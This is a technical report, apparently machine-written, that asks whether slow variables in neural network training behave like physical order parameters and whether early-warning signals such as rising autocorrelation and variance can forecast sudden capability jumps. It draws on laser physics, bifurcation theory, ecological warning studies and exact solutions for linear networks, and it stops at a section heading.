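# Slow Variables in Neural Network Training: Do They Act as Order Parameters, and Do They Warn of Sudden Capability Jumps?

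## Slow variables, order parameters and the slaving principle

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable coefficients called weights, numbering from a few thousand in small research networks to trillions in the largest language models. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the network performs its task well. Although all the weights change together, training often follows a simple pattern in which the error falls, stays flat for a long time, then falls again, and an ability that was absent for most of the run appears within a short stretch of it. The German physicist Hermann Haken, studying lasers, developed a theory of large systems in which a few slow quantities determine the many fast ones, and in 1970 he named the field synergetics. If the theory holds for neural networks, the slow quantities might explain sudden abilities and give developers advance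 warning of them.

### Training as a dynamical system

Collect all the weights into one long vector θ. The loss L(θ) is a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training examples, for instance its average squared error. The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the slope of the loss with respect to every weight, and gradient descent repeats one move against that slope:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Since the weights after a step depend only on the weights before it, training is a dynamical system, a rule that updates a state over time. (Many training methods also keep running averages of past gradients, which are then part of the state.) The gradient over all the data takes too much computation to evaluate at every step, so practitioners estimate it from a small random set of examples, called a minibatch. The minibatch gradient differs from the full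 gradient by a random error, and this minibatch noise moves the weights even where the full gradient is zero.

Whether a direction in weight space is fast or slow depends on the curvature of the loss along it. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them, and the largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. Near a minimum, a displacement along a direction of curvature λ shrinks by the factor 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.05, a displacement along a direction of curvature 10 halves at every step, while one along a direction of curvature 0.01 takes nearly 1,400 steps to halve. The flat direction is a slow mode, which is a combination of many weights or outputs that changes much more slowly than the rest of the system.

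At a saddle the gradient is also zero, but the curvature is negative along some directions, so the loss can still fall along them. A small displacement along such a direction grows by a factor of 1 + η|λ| per step. If the curvature is weak and training starts close to the saddle, the loss hardly changes for a long time, which produces a plateau in the loss curve.

A capability jump is a rise in a measured ability that is short compared with the wait before it. It can occur within a training run, when one network's score climbs late and fast, or across model sizes, when the score climbs between one size and the next in a series of separately trained networks. The slaving principle describes change over time, so it applies directly only to jumps within a run. In comparisons across sizes, size can at most act as an external condition, like the temperature of a magnet, and some of these jumps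 disappear when the ability is scored differently.

### Haken's laser

A laser holds a medium of atoms between mirrors, and an outside source pumps energy into the atoms. Under weak pumping, the atoms emit light independently, as in a lamp, and the light is a jumble of short wave trains. Above a critical pump strength, a single ordered wave appears and the atoms emit in step with it. In *Synergetics* (1980), Haken generalised this to other systems. As external conditions change, a system's old state loses its stability, and internal fluctuations excite various collective patterns, or modes. One or a few modes outgrow the others and then determine how the parts behave. Haken called the quantities that describe these modes order parameters, and he called their control over the parts slaving, a technical term to which he attached no ethical meaning. The parts also sustain the order parameters,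 as the atoms do by producing the wave that organises them. Haken compared this to language, which shapes every child who learns it but exists only through its speakers.

The equations are short enough to follow. Oppo (2025), in *Computational Physics Applied to Photonic Devices*, describes a laser by three variables: the electric field E, the polarisation P (the collective electrical response of the atoms) and the inversion D (the surplus of excited atoms over unexcited ones). Each relaxes at a rate of its own. In the common red helium-neon laser the field is by far the slowest, so polarisation and inversion adjust to whatever value the field has at the moment. With the laser in tune, P = ED and D = μ/(1 + E²), where μ is the pump strength. Substituting both into the field equation leaves one variable, and for a weak field near the threshold μ = 1 the result is

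dE/dt ≈ k[(μ − 1)E − E³]

where k is the decay rate of the field. Below threshold the only resting state is E = 0, the dark laser. Above threshold that state is unstable, and two stable ones appear at E = ±√(μ − 1), waves of equal strength and opposite phase. Mathematicians call such a change in the number or stability of resting states a bifurcation, and this type a pitchfork.

### The slaving principle, derived

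Two equations suffice to show the mechanism:

du/dt = εu − us

ds/dt = −γs + u²

The variable u grows at the small rate ε. The variable s decays at the rate γ, u replenishes it through the term u², and s in turn brakes the growth of u. Let γ be much larger than ε. Within a time of about 1/γ the starting value of s has died away, and u has barely moved. So s sits at the level where decay and supply balance. Setting ds/dt = 0 gives s ≈ u²/γ, and putting this into the equation for u gives

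du/dt ≈ εu − u³/γ

This step, called adiabatic elimination, replaces the two equations with one of the same form as the laser's and makes s a function of u. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, u stops growing at √(εγ) = 0.1, where s = 0.01.

Setting both rates of change to zero in the full system gives exactly the same resting values, s = ε and u² = εγ, whatever the size of γ, so these values are not evidence of slaving. The slaving principle adds a claim about the path the system takes to reach them. While u is small it grows like e^(εt), so u² grows at the rate 2ε, and the true value of s is u²/(γ + 2ε). With the numbers above, the slaved formula is 2% too high. With γ lowered to 0.01, equal to ε, it gives three times the true value.

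The reduced equation also produces a plateau and a jump. If u starts at 0.0001, it takes about 460 units of time to reach a tenth of its final value and another 300 to reach nine tenths. Each tenfold reduction in the starting value lengthens the plateau by 230 units without changing the climb. The rate ε is constant throughout, and the state u = 0 is unstable from the beginning. A long plateau followed by a steep rise therefore does not prove that the system crossed a bifurcation at the moment of the rise.

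### When slaving holds and when it fails

The derivation needs a gap between timescales. This gap appears near a bifurcation, where one mode's growth rate passes through zero while the others stay away from zero. Kuramoto and Nakao (2019), in *On the Concept of Dynamical Reduction*, start at the bifurcation itself, where this critical mode is neutral, neither growing nor decaying. They treat the nonlinear terms and the small distance from the bifurcation as perturbations that make the mode change slowly.

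The centre manifold theorem makes the idea rigorous. At ε = 0 the linear part of the two-variable system has the rates 0 and −γ. The theorem guarantees a curve s = h(u), tangent to the u-axis at the origin, along which the system can move without leaving it. If no direction is unstable at that point, nearby states approach the curve exponentially fast. Here the curve begins h(u) = u²/γ + 2u⁴/γ³, so adiabatic elimination gives the leading term, and the theorem justifies the higher-order corrections. Haken connected slaving to the centre manifold theorem in a 1981 paper, which *A Synergistic Approach towards Optimization of Coupled Cluster Amplitudes* (2022) cites. But the theorem's guarantee covers only some neighbourhood of a resting state, and a training run may spend little of its time in one. For large populations of coupled oscillators, Kuramoto and Nakao also know of no theory as rigorous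 as the one for a single oscillator.

Reducing a system to its slow variables also requires the fast variables to have a stable equilibrium. *Asymmetric Adaptivity induces Recurrent Synchronization in Complex Networks* (2021) freezes the slow variables, finds the equilibria of the fast ones, checks that the chosen equilibrium is stable, and substitutes it into the slow equations. If the fast variables have several stable equilibria for the same slow values, which one the system occupies also depends on its history.

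Without the gap, once γ falls below 8ε, the two-variable system spirals into its resting state instead of approaching it without oscillating. At γ = ε = 0.01, one turn of the spiral takes about 475 units of time. On each turn, u passes through the same value twice, once rising and once falling, with a different s each time, so the value of u alone doesn't determine s or the next value of u.

In many ruby, semiconductor and other solid-state lasers, the inversion relaxes slowest, the field much faster and the polarisation faster still. The polarisation can be eliminated, as expected. Taken literally, the slaving principle would also eliminate the field and keep only the inversion, but Oppo shows that this fails badly. The field and inversion oscillate against each other in damped pulses, and the motion becomes more clearly two-dimensional as the gap between their decay rates widens. This happens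 because gain almost exactly cancels loss in a running laser, so the field does not relax at its empty-cavity rate k. The decay rate of one part in isolation can therefore be misleading about which variables are slow in the coupled system. For a neural network, this means that one has to measure the rates at the current point in training.

A description of a laser by its field amplitudes alone can have a narrow range of validity, even when the field is the slowest variable. According to *Bistability and mode interaction in microlasers* (2008), this description holds only when the laser is slightly above threshold. With two light modes of different frequency, the inversion must also relax much faster than the beat between them, and few such lasers meet this condition.

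Unlike a network trained by gradient descent, the two-variable example does not follow the gradient of any loss. In gradient descent, the influence of s on the motion of u must equal the influence of u on the motion of s, because both come from the same second derivative. In the example, they are −u and 2u. A fast, stable variable can still be eliminated in gradient descent, but the spiral cannot occur, at least for very small steps without noise or momentum, because the Hessian is symmetric and its eigenvalues are therefore real. Without a gap in timescales, the supposedly fast weights will usually lag behind the values set by the slow ones instead of oscillating, so the absence of oscillations does not show that slaving holds.

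### What makes a quantity an order parameter

The term "order parameter" is older than synergetics. *Theories of Matter* (2010) traces the framework to the physicist Lev Landau, who in 1937 described phase transitions as the breaking of a symmetry. The order parameter describes how the symmetry breaks and by how much. In a ferromagnet it is the magnetisation, an arrow whose direction shows which of the equivalent orientations the material has taken and whose length shows how strongly it is ordered. The lecture notes *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (2019) are more exact, requiring that the order parameter average to zero in symmetric states and take a different non-zero value in each state that breaks the symmetry. In the two-variable example, u qualifies because it is zero before the transition and +0.1 or −0.1 after it, but the slaved variable s does not, because it equals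 0.01 in both outcomes.

Physicists attach two further conditions. First, a phase transition in the strict sense requires a practically unlimited number of components, and *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) explains that a magnet's transition is sharp only without an external field, since any field that favours one direction turns it into a smooth crossover. Networks are finite, and their training data usually favour one solution from the start, much as a field would, so we should expect their transitions to be smooth too. Second, *Landau, Ginzburg, Devonshire and others* (2020) points out that an order parameter defined by the pattern to which the old state becomes unstable is well defined only close to the critical point.

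A low-dimensional training path, in which two or three axes capture most of the weights' movement, does not by itself meet any of these requirements. A long random walk in a space of very many dimensions gives a similar picture, although it has no preferred direction and no collective behaviour. Its best-fitting axis captures 6/π² of the variance, about 61%, and the best two capture about 76%.

Slowness is no better as a criterion. Kuramoto and Nakao note that neutral modes can come from continuous symmetries as well as bifurcations, and neural networks have many such symmetries. For example, if a unit passes positive inputs on unchanged and outputs zero for negative ones, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights does not affect the network's output. The loss is therefore flat along that direction, and under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference between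 the squared lengths of the two sets of weights stays constant throughout training. This difference is as slow as a variable can be, but it does not indicate what the network can do.

Deep learning theory also uses "order parameter" in a wider sense. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), the order parameters are averages over the many units of a layer, such as the overlap between the layer's states at two different times. In the calculation, these averages take definite values and obey their own equations, and each unit is affected by the others only through them. This is a strong result about summarising a network, but it does not require the averages to be slow or anything to change character at a transition. A quantity that depends on two times is also a whole function, whereas Haken would have used a few numbers. In this report, an order parameter is a single number, or a few,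 that describes the collective state of a system and changes character at a transition.

### Three questions for every case

A few variables are closed if their current values are enough to predict their own future and determine the rest of the system. Two runs that agree in those variables should then continue alike, even if they differ in other details. If the runs diverge, the set is missing a variable. Closure doesn't guarantee long forecasts, because even a few order parameters can move chaotically, as Haken warned. The standard example is the Lorenz model, a set of three equations that Haken showed in 1975 to be equivalent to those of a tuned laser. In Oppo's simulation, two copies of the model that start less than 0.0005 apart stay close for around 15 units of time and then diverge completely.

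The few variables have control if changing them changes the outcome. The two-variable example shows that control is separate from closure. Someone who recorded only the slaved variable s would find that it obeys a closed equation, ds/dt ≈ 2s(ε − s), so by the test of closure it looks like a governing variable. But raising s by 0.01 during the wait delays the jump by only about one unit of time, and s returns to its old level within a few units. Doubling u instead makes the jump come 69 units earlier, and reversing the sign of u makes the system end in the opposite state.

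Philosophers have drawn the same distinction. *How causal is "circular causality"?* (Schmietendorf, 2026) takes up Achim Stephan's two readings of the slaving principle. On the descriptive reading, a few variables suffice to represent the behaviour of the whole. On the causal reading, whatever those variables stand for determines what the parts do. Stephan considers it a fallacy to move from one to the other without further argument. Whether an order parameter has causal powers beyond those of its parts remains disputed, and Schmietendorf sees the current debate leaning towards the view that it has no such additional powers. In neural networks, experiments can answer the more modest question of whether changing a chosen combination of weights changes how training proceeds. An experimenter can stop a run, alter that combination, leave the others alone and let training continue. Such experiments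 matter all the more because a sudden rise in a learning curve is compatible with many mechanisms. As Haken conceded, very different systems can share the same large-scale behaviour, so the behaviour alone does not reveal the mechanism.

To warn of jumps, the variables must move before them, and only before real ones. In the example, suppose that the visible score is proportional to s. Then u reaches a tenth of its final value about 120 time units before the score does. A quantity that rises steadily while the score is still flat is called a progress measure, and its lead time is the number of training steps between the warning and the jump. Moving early is easier than avoiding false alarms. If ε turned negative at time 500, u would have climbed for hundreds of time units just as before, then fallen back without a jump. The false alarm rate is the share of runs or periods without a jump in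 which the warning fires, and it can't be estimated from successful runs alone. A variable can provide a warning without satisfying closure or control, as a barometer warns of storms without causing them. Conversely, a variable that completely governs a jump may move too late to be useful. Slower recovery from small disturbances can also be a warning, but only when a stable state is becoming unstable. It doesn't apply to a network leaving a saddle, because that state was already unstable.

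## Critical slowing down and how to judge a warning

As a system's resting state loses stability, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances. This is called critical slowing down, and it appeals to forecasters because they can look for it without knowing the system's equations. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, gathered evidence from fish stocks, past climates and the brain before epileptic seizures, and argued that sudden shifts in very different systems may share the same few signals. In a neural network, such a signal might let developers expect a jump before they knew which ability was about to appear. How far they could trust it depends on the type of transition and on how often the signal appears without a jump.

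### Autocorrelation and variance

Let y be a system's distance from its resting state. Without disturbances, y decays at the recovery rate λ, so it shrinks by the factor e^(−λ) in one unit of time. Now let a random disturbance ξ, with mean zero and variance σ², displace the system once per unit of time:

y(t + 1) = e^(−λ) y(t) + ξ(t)

The autocorrelation is the correlation between each value of y and the next. Since every disturbance is independent of what came before, the autocorrelation is simply e^(−λ). Once the fluctuations have settled, their variance V must be the same before and after each step, which means V = e^(−2λ)V + σ². Solving for V gives

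V = σ² / (1 − e^(−2λ))

| Recovery rate λ | Time for a disturbance to halve | Autocorrelation | Variance, in units of σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.16 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.99 | 50.5 |

As λ approaches zero, the autocorrelation approaches 1 and the variance grows without limit. Scheffer and colleagues simulated a harvested population far from collapse and close to it. Nearer collapse, the correlation between successive states rose from 0.76 to 0.90, and the standard deviation rose from 0.016 to 0.091.

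Stronger disturbances raise the variance even if λ stays the same, but they don't affect the autocorrelation. Measurement errors lower the autocorrelation and can hide a rise in it. Short records make both estimates imprecise. With 100 samples at λ = 0.1, the standard error is about 0.04 for the autocorrelation and about 45% for the variance. At λ = 0.01, estimating the variance equally well takes ten times as many samples, so an observer needs longer records as the system approaches the transition.

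### The same signals in gradient descent

Gradient descent along a single direction of curvature h obeys the same kind of equation. The loss is ½hw², where w is the displacement from the minimum, and the minibatch gradient is hw plus a random error ξ of variance σ². With learning rate η, each step is

w ← (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

The autocorrelation is therefore 1 − ηh, and the condition V = (1 − ηh)²V + η²σ² gives

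V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020), in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived this result and extended it to many weights. Earlier theories modeled training as a continuous flow, which gives a variance of ησ²/(2h). The two formulas agree when ηh is small, but at ηh = 1.9 the exact variance is 20 times the continuous-flow value.

The exact formula contains two distinct instabilities. As h approaches zero the valley flattens, each step corrects less of the displacement, and the autocorrelation approaches +1. As ηh approaches 2, the valley becomes too steep for the learning rate. Each step overshoots the minimum and lands almost equally far away on the other side, so the autocorrelation approaches −1. The variance diverges in both cases. (Momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous step to each new one, raises the upper limit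 from 2 to 2(1 + μ).)

An alarm set for rising autocorrelation would therefore miss the overshooting instability. Networks trained on their full dataset at every step often approach this instability and then stay near it while they continue to learn. The logging interval can also hide the overshooting. At ηh = 1.99, successive values of w have an autocorrelation of −0.99, but values saved every tenth step have an autocorrelation of (−0.99)¹⁰, or about +0.90.

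Lowering the learning rate η, which developers routinely do during a run, can trigger a false alarm. With h = 1, a cut from η = 0.1 to 0.01 raises the autocorrelation from 0.90 to 0.99, the same change as in the last two rows of the table, although the curvature has not changed and no transition is near. The variance falls from 0.053σ² to 0.005σ², so it would seem safer to sound the alarm only when both the autocorrelation and the variance rise.

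But minibatch noise weakens that rule. Near a minimum, the variance of the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature, an approximation that Liu, Ziyin and Ueda call somewhat crude. If σ² = ch, with c a constant, the formula becomes V = cη/(2 − ηh). As the valley flattens, V then approaches cη/2 instead of diverging, while the autocorrelation still approaches 1. A monitor that requires both variance and autocorrelation to rise could therefore miss a real loss of stability.

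Networks allow a more direct test, which Scheffer and colleagues consider impractical for most natural systems. An experimenter can copy the network mid-run, push the copy slightly along a chosen direction, and train both versions on identical minibatches. Near a minimum, the gap between them shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηh per step, and most of the noise cancels because both versions receive it. Since the learning rate η is known, the experimenter can solve for h and avoid the false alarm just described.

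### Which transitions give a warning

A laser turns on through a continuous transition, in which the new state grows from zero. Below threshold, a weak field decays at the rate k(1 − μ), which falls linearly to zero as the pump strength μ approaches 1. An observer who disturbed the laser at several pump strengths below threshold and measured the decay rate each time could extrapolate to the threshold before reaching it.

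An abrupt collapse can have the same warning if the system approaches it slowly. In a fold bifurcation, a stable resting state meets an unstable one and both disappear. The simplest equation with this behaviour is dx/dt = r − x². For positive r, the state x = √r is stable and has the recovery rate 2√r, while x = −√r is unstable. As r drifts from 1 to 0.01, the recovery rate drops from 2 to 0.2 before the jump occurs. Once r is negative, the system has no resting state and moves away. Because the recovery rate depends on the square root of r, halving r lowers it by only 29%, and the slowing is concentrated near the fold. If r changes quickly, the system can pass the fold before its fluctuations have time to grow.

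The disturbances must also reach the direction that is losing stability, and the observer must measure something that depends on that direction. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a model of young fish, adult fish and predators that collapses at a fold. Variance and autocorrelation rose before the collapse only in the number of young fish, and only when the noise acted on the young fish alone. When identical noise acted on all three groups, neither signal appeared. *Time scale of resilience loss* gives salinity in lakes as an example of a variable too loosely tied to algal blooms to be useful. This problem is likely to be worse in a neural network, where a few directions out of millions may be losing stability and an average over all the weights would hide them.

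Other sudden changes need not give this warning. A system with two stable states can switch because an unusual run of disturbances carries it over the barrier between them. Its recovery rate stays constant, so there is no trend to detect. Minibatch noise could move a network from one minimum to another in this way. A sudden change from outside, such as a flood in a lake or a new mix of training data, can also cause a switch with no gradual approach to observe.

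In a first-order transition between two stable basins, a different state becomes favoured while the old one is still stable. Water cooled below its freezing point, for example, can remain liquid until a crystal forms and spreads. Similarly, in some models of dry grassland, a local disturbance spreads and converts the whole landscape once rainfall passes a certain level, although each undisturbed patch is still far from its own fold. Researchers also call a jump first-order when the system stays in its old state all the way to the fold, and in that case it does slow down.

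Chaotic systems are another exception. Hastings and Wysham (2010), in *Regime Shifts in Ecological Systems Can Occur with No Warning*, argued that many ecological systems lack the smooth landscape of valleys that the usual derivations assume. In one of their models, a three-species food chain occupies six patches of habitat. While random variation in the environment is low, all three species coexist in a chaotic but persistent pattern. A small increase in that variation drives the top predator extinct and leaves the survivors in a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes as the model approaches this shift.

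The signals can also appear when no jump is coming. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of grazed prey in which the population declines smoothly as grazing increases, with no bifurcation. Recovery slows in the middle of the decline, and variance and autocorrelation rise much as they would before a fold. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the signals but have no critical transition. More data would not remove these false alarms, because the system really is recovering more slowly.

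### Leaving a saddle

A saddle is unstable from the start, so no recovery rate passes through zero before the network leaves it. While the network is near the saddle, disturbances along directions of positive curvature decay at a constant rate. Along a direction of negative curvature h, a displacement of initial size δ grows by a factor of 1 + η|h| per step, where η is the learning rate. If the jump becomes visible when the displacement reaches size κ, the network stays near the saddle for ln(κ/δ)/ln(1 + η|h|) steps.

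Slow movement on a plateau near a saddle is easily mistaken for slow recovery near a flattening minimum. Variance measured in a moving window rises in both cases, at the saddle because random disturbances accumulate along the unstable direction. Regressing each displacement on the previous one can distinguish the two. The coefficient approaches 1 from below near a flattening minimum, while at a saddle it is 1 + η|h|, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature along the unstable direction. If η|h| is 0.01 in both cases, the coefficients are 0.99 and 1.01, and telling them apart reliably takes a long, clean record.

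Kuehn, Zschaler and Gross (2014), in *Early warning signs for saddle-escape transitions in complex networks*, looked for a warning sign for this case. They concluded that no method can detect the escape far in advance, because an unpredictable disturbance triggers it, but that the departure follows a recognisable pattern. The logarithm of the distance between the system's positions at different times falls linearly as the system approaches a saddle and rises linearly as it leaves, and the slope of the rise is the growth rate. In a noisy two-variable example with a true growth rate of 0.5, estimates from this slope were 0.51 and 0.57.

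The test on real data used measles reports from 60 British cities, issued every two weeks between 1944 and 1966. The method raised an alarm when the estimated growth rate exceeded a threshold. An alarm counted as correct if infections passed a tenth of the largest outbreak within the next five reports, or about two and a half months. The method did better than chance, but it gave unreliable slopes and false alarms on short stretches of data, and it caught few outbreaks on long stretches because these still contained the approach to the saddle.

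If a developer applied this method to a network, it would serve as a progress measure, like u in the two-variable example, and not as a test for critical slowing down. The developer would have to measure something that depends strongly on the unstable direction, which is much easier when theory has already identified that direction.

### The record in ecology and climate

*Reversal Of A Cyanobacterial Bloom In Response To Early Warnings* (2017) describes one of the most convincing successes, an experiment led by Michael Pace. His team gradually added nutrients to a lake to cause a bloom of cyanobacteria, and monitored two other lakes for comparison, one that received no nutrients and one that received them throughout. The team stopped adding nutrients to the experimental lake when its warning indicators exceeded limits set in advance. Algal pigments there soon fell to levels similar to those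 in the untreated lake, while the lake that received nutrients throughout developed a large bloom. According to the University of Virginia, the warnings came more than two weeks before the bloom.

The experiment shows that an alarm can come early enough to act on. It is weaker evidence that the alarm worked because of critical slowing down, since cutting off the nutrients would probably have helped whatever the indicators had measured. The researchers also knew they were pushing the lake towards a bloom, and one untreated lake is far too few to establish a false alarm rate. An earlier whole-lake experiment by Carpenter and colleagues (2011) had a similar strength and limit. They added largemouth bass to change the food web and compared the lake with an unmanipulated one.

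The signals did much worse in a test by Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*. They used data from a simulated population approaching collapse (40 points), a laboratory population of water fleas (16 points) and an Antarctic ice-core record leading into a glaciation (121 points). They fitted two models to each dataset, one of a stable system and one of a system approaching a fold. They then generated 500 artificial series from each model and checked how well a rising trend in variance could separate the two groups. For comparison, they tried a likelihood method, which fits both models to a series and compares how probable the data are under each.

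| Data | Detected by variance at 5% false alarms | Detected by likelihood at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance at 90% detection | False alarms from likelihood at 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that fired at random 5% of the time would also detect 5% of collapses, so variance was practically useless for the two real data sets. Autocorrelation also did little better than chance on them, even though the artificial series satisfied the assumptions behind both signals. The likelihood method had the advantage of fitting the same models that had produced the series, so its perfect score on the ice core doesn't prove that the real climate went through a fold.

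Studies of past climate disagree about whether slowing down precedes abrupt changes. Scheffer and colleagues cite an analysis that found a significant rise in autocorrelation before all eight abrupt changes it examined, including the glaciation of Antarctica about 34 million years ago. But Boettiger and colleagues report that Ditlevsen and Johnsen examined 25 abrupt changes during the last glacial period, found no slowing down, and attributed the changes to random fluctuations. A later analysis of the same events reached a different conclusion.

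The studies included all these events because a shift had happened, and selecting events this way can produce a signal by itself. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under constant conditions, with nothing pushing it towards a bifurcation. It went extinct by chance in 266 of 1,000 runs. They then analysed the period just before each of these collapses, as one would with a historical record. Variance and autocorrelation rose more often in these periods than in runs they had not selected for collapse.

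To cross the barrier, a population must take many steps in the same direction within a short time, or the pull of the stable state brings it back. A window that ends just before the collapse captures this excursion, which looks like fluctuations growing and becoming more correlated. Lining up training runs at their jumps and looking for trends just beforehand introduces the same bias. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments that count every run, whether or not it ended in collapse. These are far cheaper for neural networks than for lakes, at least when the networks are small.

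Recent work has not settled how useful the signals are outside experiments. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues conclude that they are of limited use on real lake data (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, 2023). Lakes should be a favourable case, since the review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* treats shallow lakes as the ecosystems where theory gives the strongest reason to expect critical slowing down.

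Machine learning has done well on simulations. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Early Predictor for the Onset of Critical Transitions in Networked Dynamical Systems*, trained a neural network to predict the grazing rate at which a simulated ecosystem would collapse. From 20 successive observations, its average error was 0.7% of the range of grazing rates in the simulations. It also predicted when coupled oscillators would synchronise, with an average error of about 2%. But every series in these two tests led up to a transition, so the tests did not measure how often the network would predict a transition when none was coming.

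### Scoring a warning

A fair test of a warning defines the jump independently of the warning, for instance as a rise in test accuracy from below 20% to above 80% within 1,000 steps. The lead time runs from the alarm to the start of that rise, because measuring to the end would include time when accuracy was already climbing. The alarm may use only data available when it fires. This rules out smoothing with a centred window, which is common in plots of training runs, because it uses later values to compute earlier ones and can make a signal appear earlier by up to half the window's width.

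A long lead time does not by itself show that a warning signal works. An alarm that fires at the first step of every run detects every jump and has the longest possible lead time. If all runs of an experiment jump near step 10,000, an alarm that always fires at step 8,000 looks accurate although it measures nothing about the network. A proposed signal should therefore predict jumps better than the step count and the ordinary loss curve do, and it should keep working when a change of settings moves the jump.

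Runs or periods without a jump serve as controls for measuring the false alarm rate. They should match the other runs in everything else, including the learning rate schedule, because otherwise the alarm may be responding to some incidental difference. There must also be enough of them, since even if none of 30 independent control runs sets off an alarm, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence. A run is a poor control if the jump might have come with more training.

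Every alarm needs a threshold, and lowering it catches more jumps but causes more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance. ROC curves are good for comparing signals, but a working alarm uses one threshold. If researchers choose it after seeing where the jumps fell, they can nearly always find one that seems to work. They should choose the threshold, the quantity to monitor, the window length and the smoothing on one set of runs, then test those choices on another.

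The choice of quantity matters because developers record many at once. If they monitor 20 independent quantities, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given period, the chance of at least one false alarm in that period is 64%. So someone who searches the logs after a jump will usually find a quantity that moved beforehand.

When jumps are rare, most of an alarm's warnings can be false even if its error rates are low. Suppose that 5% of periods precede a jump, and that an alarm fires in 90% of these periods and in 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 periods, it fires in 45 of the 50 that precede a jump and in 95 of the other 950. Only 45 of its 140 warnings, or 32%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of jump and control periods, 90% would be correct.

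Catching every jump would raise the share of correct alarms only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 83%. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since a jump follows only 5 of the 860 periods without one, or 0.6%. Whether 32% is good enough depends on how people respond to an alarm. It may well justify saving a copy of the network and running extra tests, but it would be a poor reason to abandon an expensive training run.

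## Linear networks and Boltzmann machines: learning one mode at a time

A linear network has no activation functions. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, so the whole network can compute only what a single matrix can. Its training is still nonlinear because the layers multiply one another, and its loss curve has the same plateaus and steep drops seen in more capable networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for a network with two layers of weights. Their solution gives the time of every drop, so the questions of closure, control and warning can all be answered exactly here.

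### The equation for one mode

The network turns an input x into the output W₂W₁x. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, whose components are uncorrelated and vary equally. Everything training can use is then in one matrix, the correlations between inputs and target outputs. The singular value decomposition of this matrix splits the task into modes, each of which pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs. The singular value s measures how strongly the two patterns occur together. (It has nothing to do with the slaved variable s of the earlier example.)

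Let p be the strength with which the first layer passes a mode's input pattern to the hidden units, and q the strength with which the second layer passes it on to the output pattern. The network's response to the mode is a = pq, and the correct response is s. Under gradient descent with small steps,

τ dp/dt = q(s − pq)

τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is the reciprocal of the learning rate. Each strength grows in proportion to the other, so while both are small, neither grows fast. If p = q, the product rule gives a single equation for a:

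τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Starting from a₀, its solution is the S-shaped curve

a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ))

which reaches half its final height at t = (τ/2s) ln(s/a₀ − 1). Suppose that two modes, with s = 3 and s = 1, both start at 0.001. The stronger is half learned at about 1.33τ and the weaker at about 3.45τ. At a learning rate of 0.001, that means after about 1,330 and 3,450 steps. The loss in the table is half the sum of the squared errors (s − a)².

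| Time | Strength of the mode with s = 3 | Strength of the mode with s = 1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 5.00 |
| 0.5τ | 0.020 | 0.003 | 4.94 |
| 1τ | 0.36 | 0.007 | 3.99 |
| 1.5τ | 2.19 | 0.020 | 0.81 |
| 2τ | 2.95 | 0.052 | 0.45 |
| 2.5τ | 3.00 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 3.5τ | 3.00 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 4.5τ | 3.00 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

The loss drops sharply, levels off and then drops again. As in the two-variable example, a smaller initial value lengthens only the waits before the drops. With an initial value of 10⁻⁶, which Saxe and colleagues used in their simulations, the two modes are half learned at 2.49τ and 6.91τ, and the loss falls only from 0.51 to 0.48 between 3τ and 5τ.

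When p = q, the equation becomes τ dp/dt = sp − p³. This is the laser equation again, with s in place of μ − 1, the distance above threshold. Each mode behaves like a laser whose pump is above threshold from the start, so nothing becomes unstable during training.

The formula depends on the balance between the layers and the alignment of the modes at the start of training. In general, p² − q² keeps its starting value k throughout training, and τ da/dt = √(k² + 4a²)(s − a). If k is large, a approaches s exponentially from the first step, with no plateau. Small starting weights make k small. Alignment means that each mode has its own direction among the hidden units. Without it, the modes compete and their equations no longer separate.

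Saxe and colleagues tested how much the initial alignment matters on a task with 32 items of 1,000 features each, where the similarities between items followed a five-level branching tree. Linear networks that started from small, unaligned random weights followed the formula reasonably well. So did a network with the S-shaped tanh activation function, but the researchers expected that result to depend on the task.

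Under these assumptions the mode strengths are closed, meaning that each one's future can be predicted from its current value alone. On the tree task, 32 of them replace more than 30,000 weights. They also control when a mode is learned, but not what the network finally learns. Doubling the starting strength of the mode with s = 1 makes its step come 0.35τ earlier, and a still ends at s. A mode with p = q = 0 exactly would never grow, although the slightest noise would start it growing. In practice timing can still determine what the network learns, because a mode whose step has not come when training ends is missing from the finished network.

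### Directions settle before strengths

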